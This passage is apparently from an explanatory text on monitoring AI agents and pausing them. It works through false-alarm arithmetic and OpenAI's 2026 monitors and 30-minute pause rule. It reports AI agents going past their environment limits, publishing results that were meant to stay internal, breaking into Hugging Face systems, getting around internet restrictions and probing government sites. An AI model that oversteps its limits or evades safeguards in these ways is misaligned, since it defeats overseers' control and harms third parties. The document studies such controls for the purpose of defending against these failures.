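| What it misses | Rare, severe acts | A gradual decline in which no single answer is alarming |

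As with the daily drift test, most alarms are false when real violations are rare. If the agent takes 4,000 actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, the insurer gets 146 false alarms a year and perhaps one real violation. But if a short pause costs $100 and a wrong payment costs $50,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real violation exceeds 0.2%.

### Pauses at OpenAI in 2026

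OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused an internal deployment after a few incidents, even though the model was also doing useful research. Some staff had access to the model, which was built to work alone for long periods. It sometimes kept going past the limits of its assigned environment, and in one case it published results that it had instructions to share only inside the company. The existing evaluations had not detected this behaviour.

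In response to the incidents, OpenAI introduced a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions in a session. Its earlier controls mostly judged one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks.

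Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI graded its own results and published neither the number of reruns nor the share caught. With 20 reruns and no serious miss, for example, the true rate of serious misses could be as high as 14%.

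In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that there had been signs of trouble beforehand. OpenAI's response included an explicit single-event trigger, which it set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

1. Automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions during training and evaluation.
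2. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams.
3. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Forlini (2026), reporting for Fortune, describes the same 30-minute limit. Under the rule, an unresolved alarm leads to a pause, which reverses the usual burden of proof. This suits a case where waiting could do much more harm than stopping. The monitoring takes a lot of computing, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it covers.

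The next test of these arrangements came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report. A monitor raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response took five times as long as the rule allows. A team should therefore test the automatic stop as well as the monitor, and make one person responsible for confirming that the activity has ended.

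OpenAI permanently stopped the affected training run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and done further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI paused training hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

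The report's condition is easier to check than the statement's, because a team can test whether a particular gap is closed, while confidence has no agreed measure. But the report's condition still doesn't specify how much red-teaming is enough. The insurer could require its payment agent to go through 300 adversarial test tasks without making a forbidden payment. Passing all of them would show, at the 95% confidence level, that the agent makes such payments on at most 1% of tasks of that kind.
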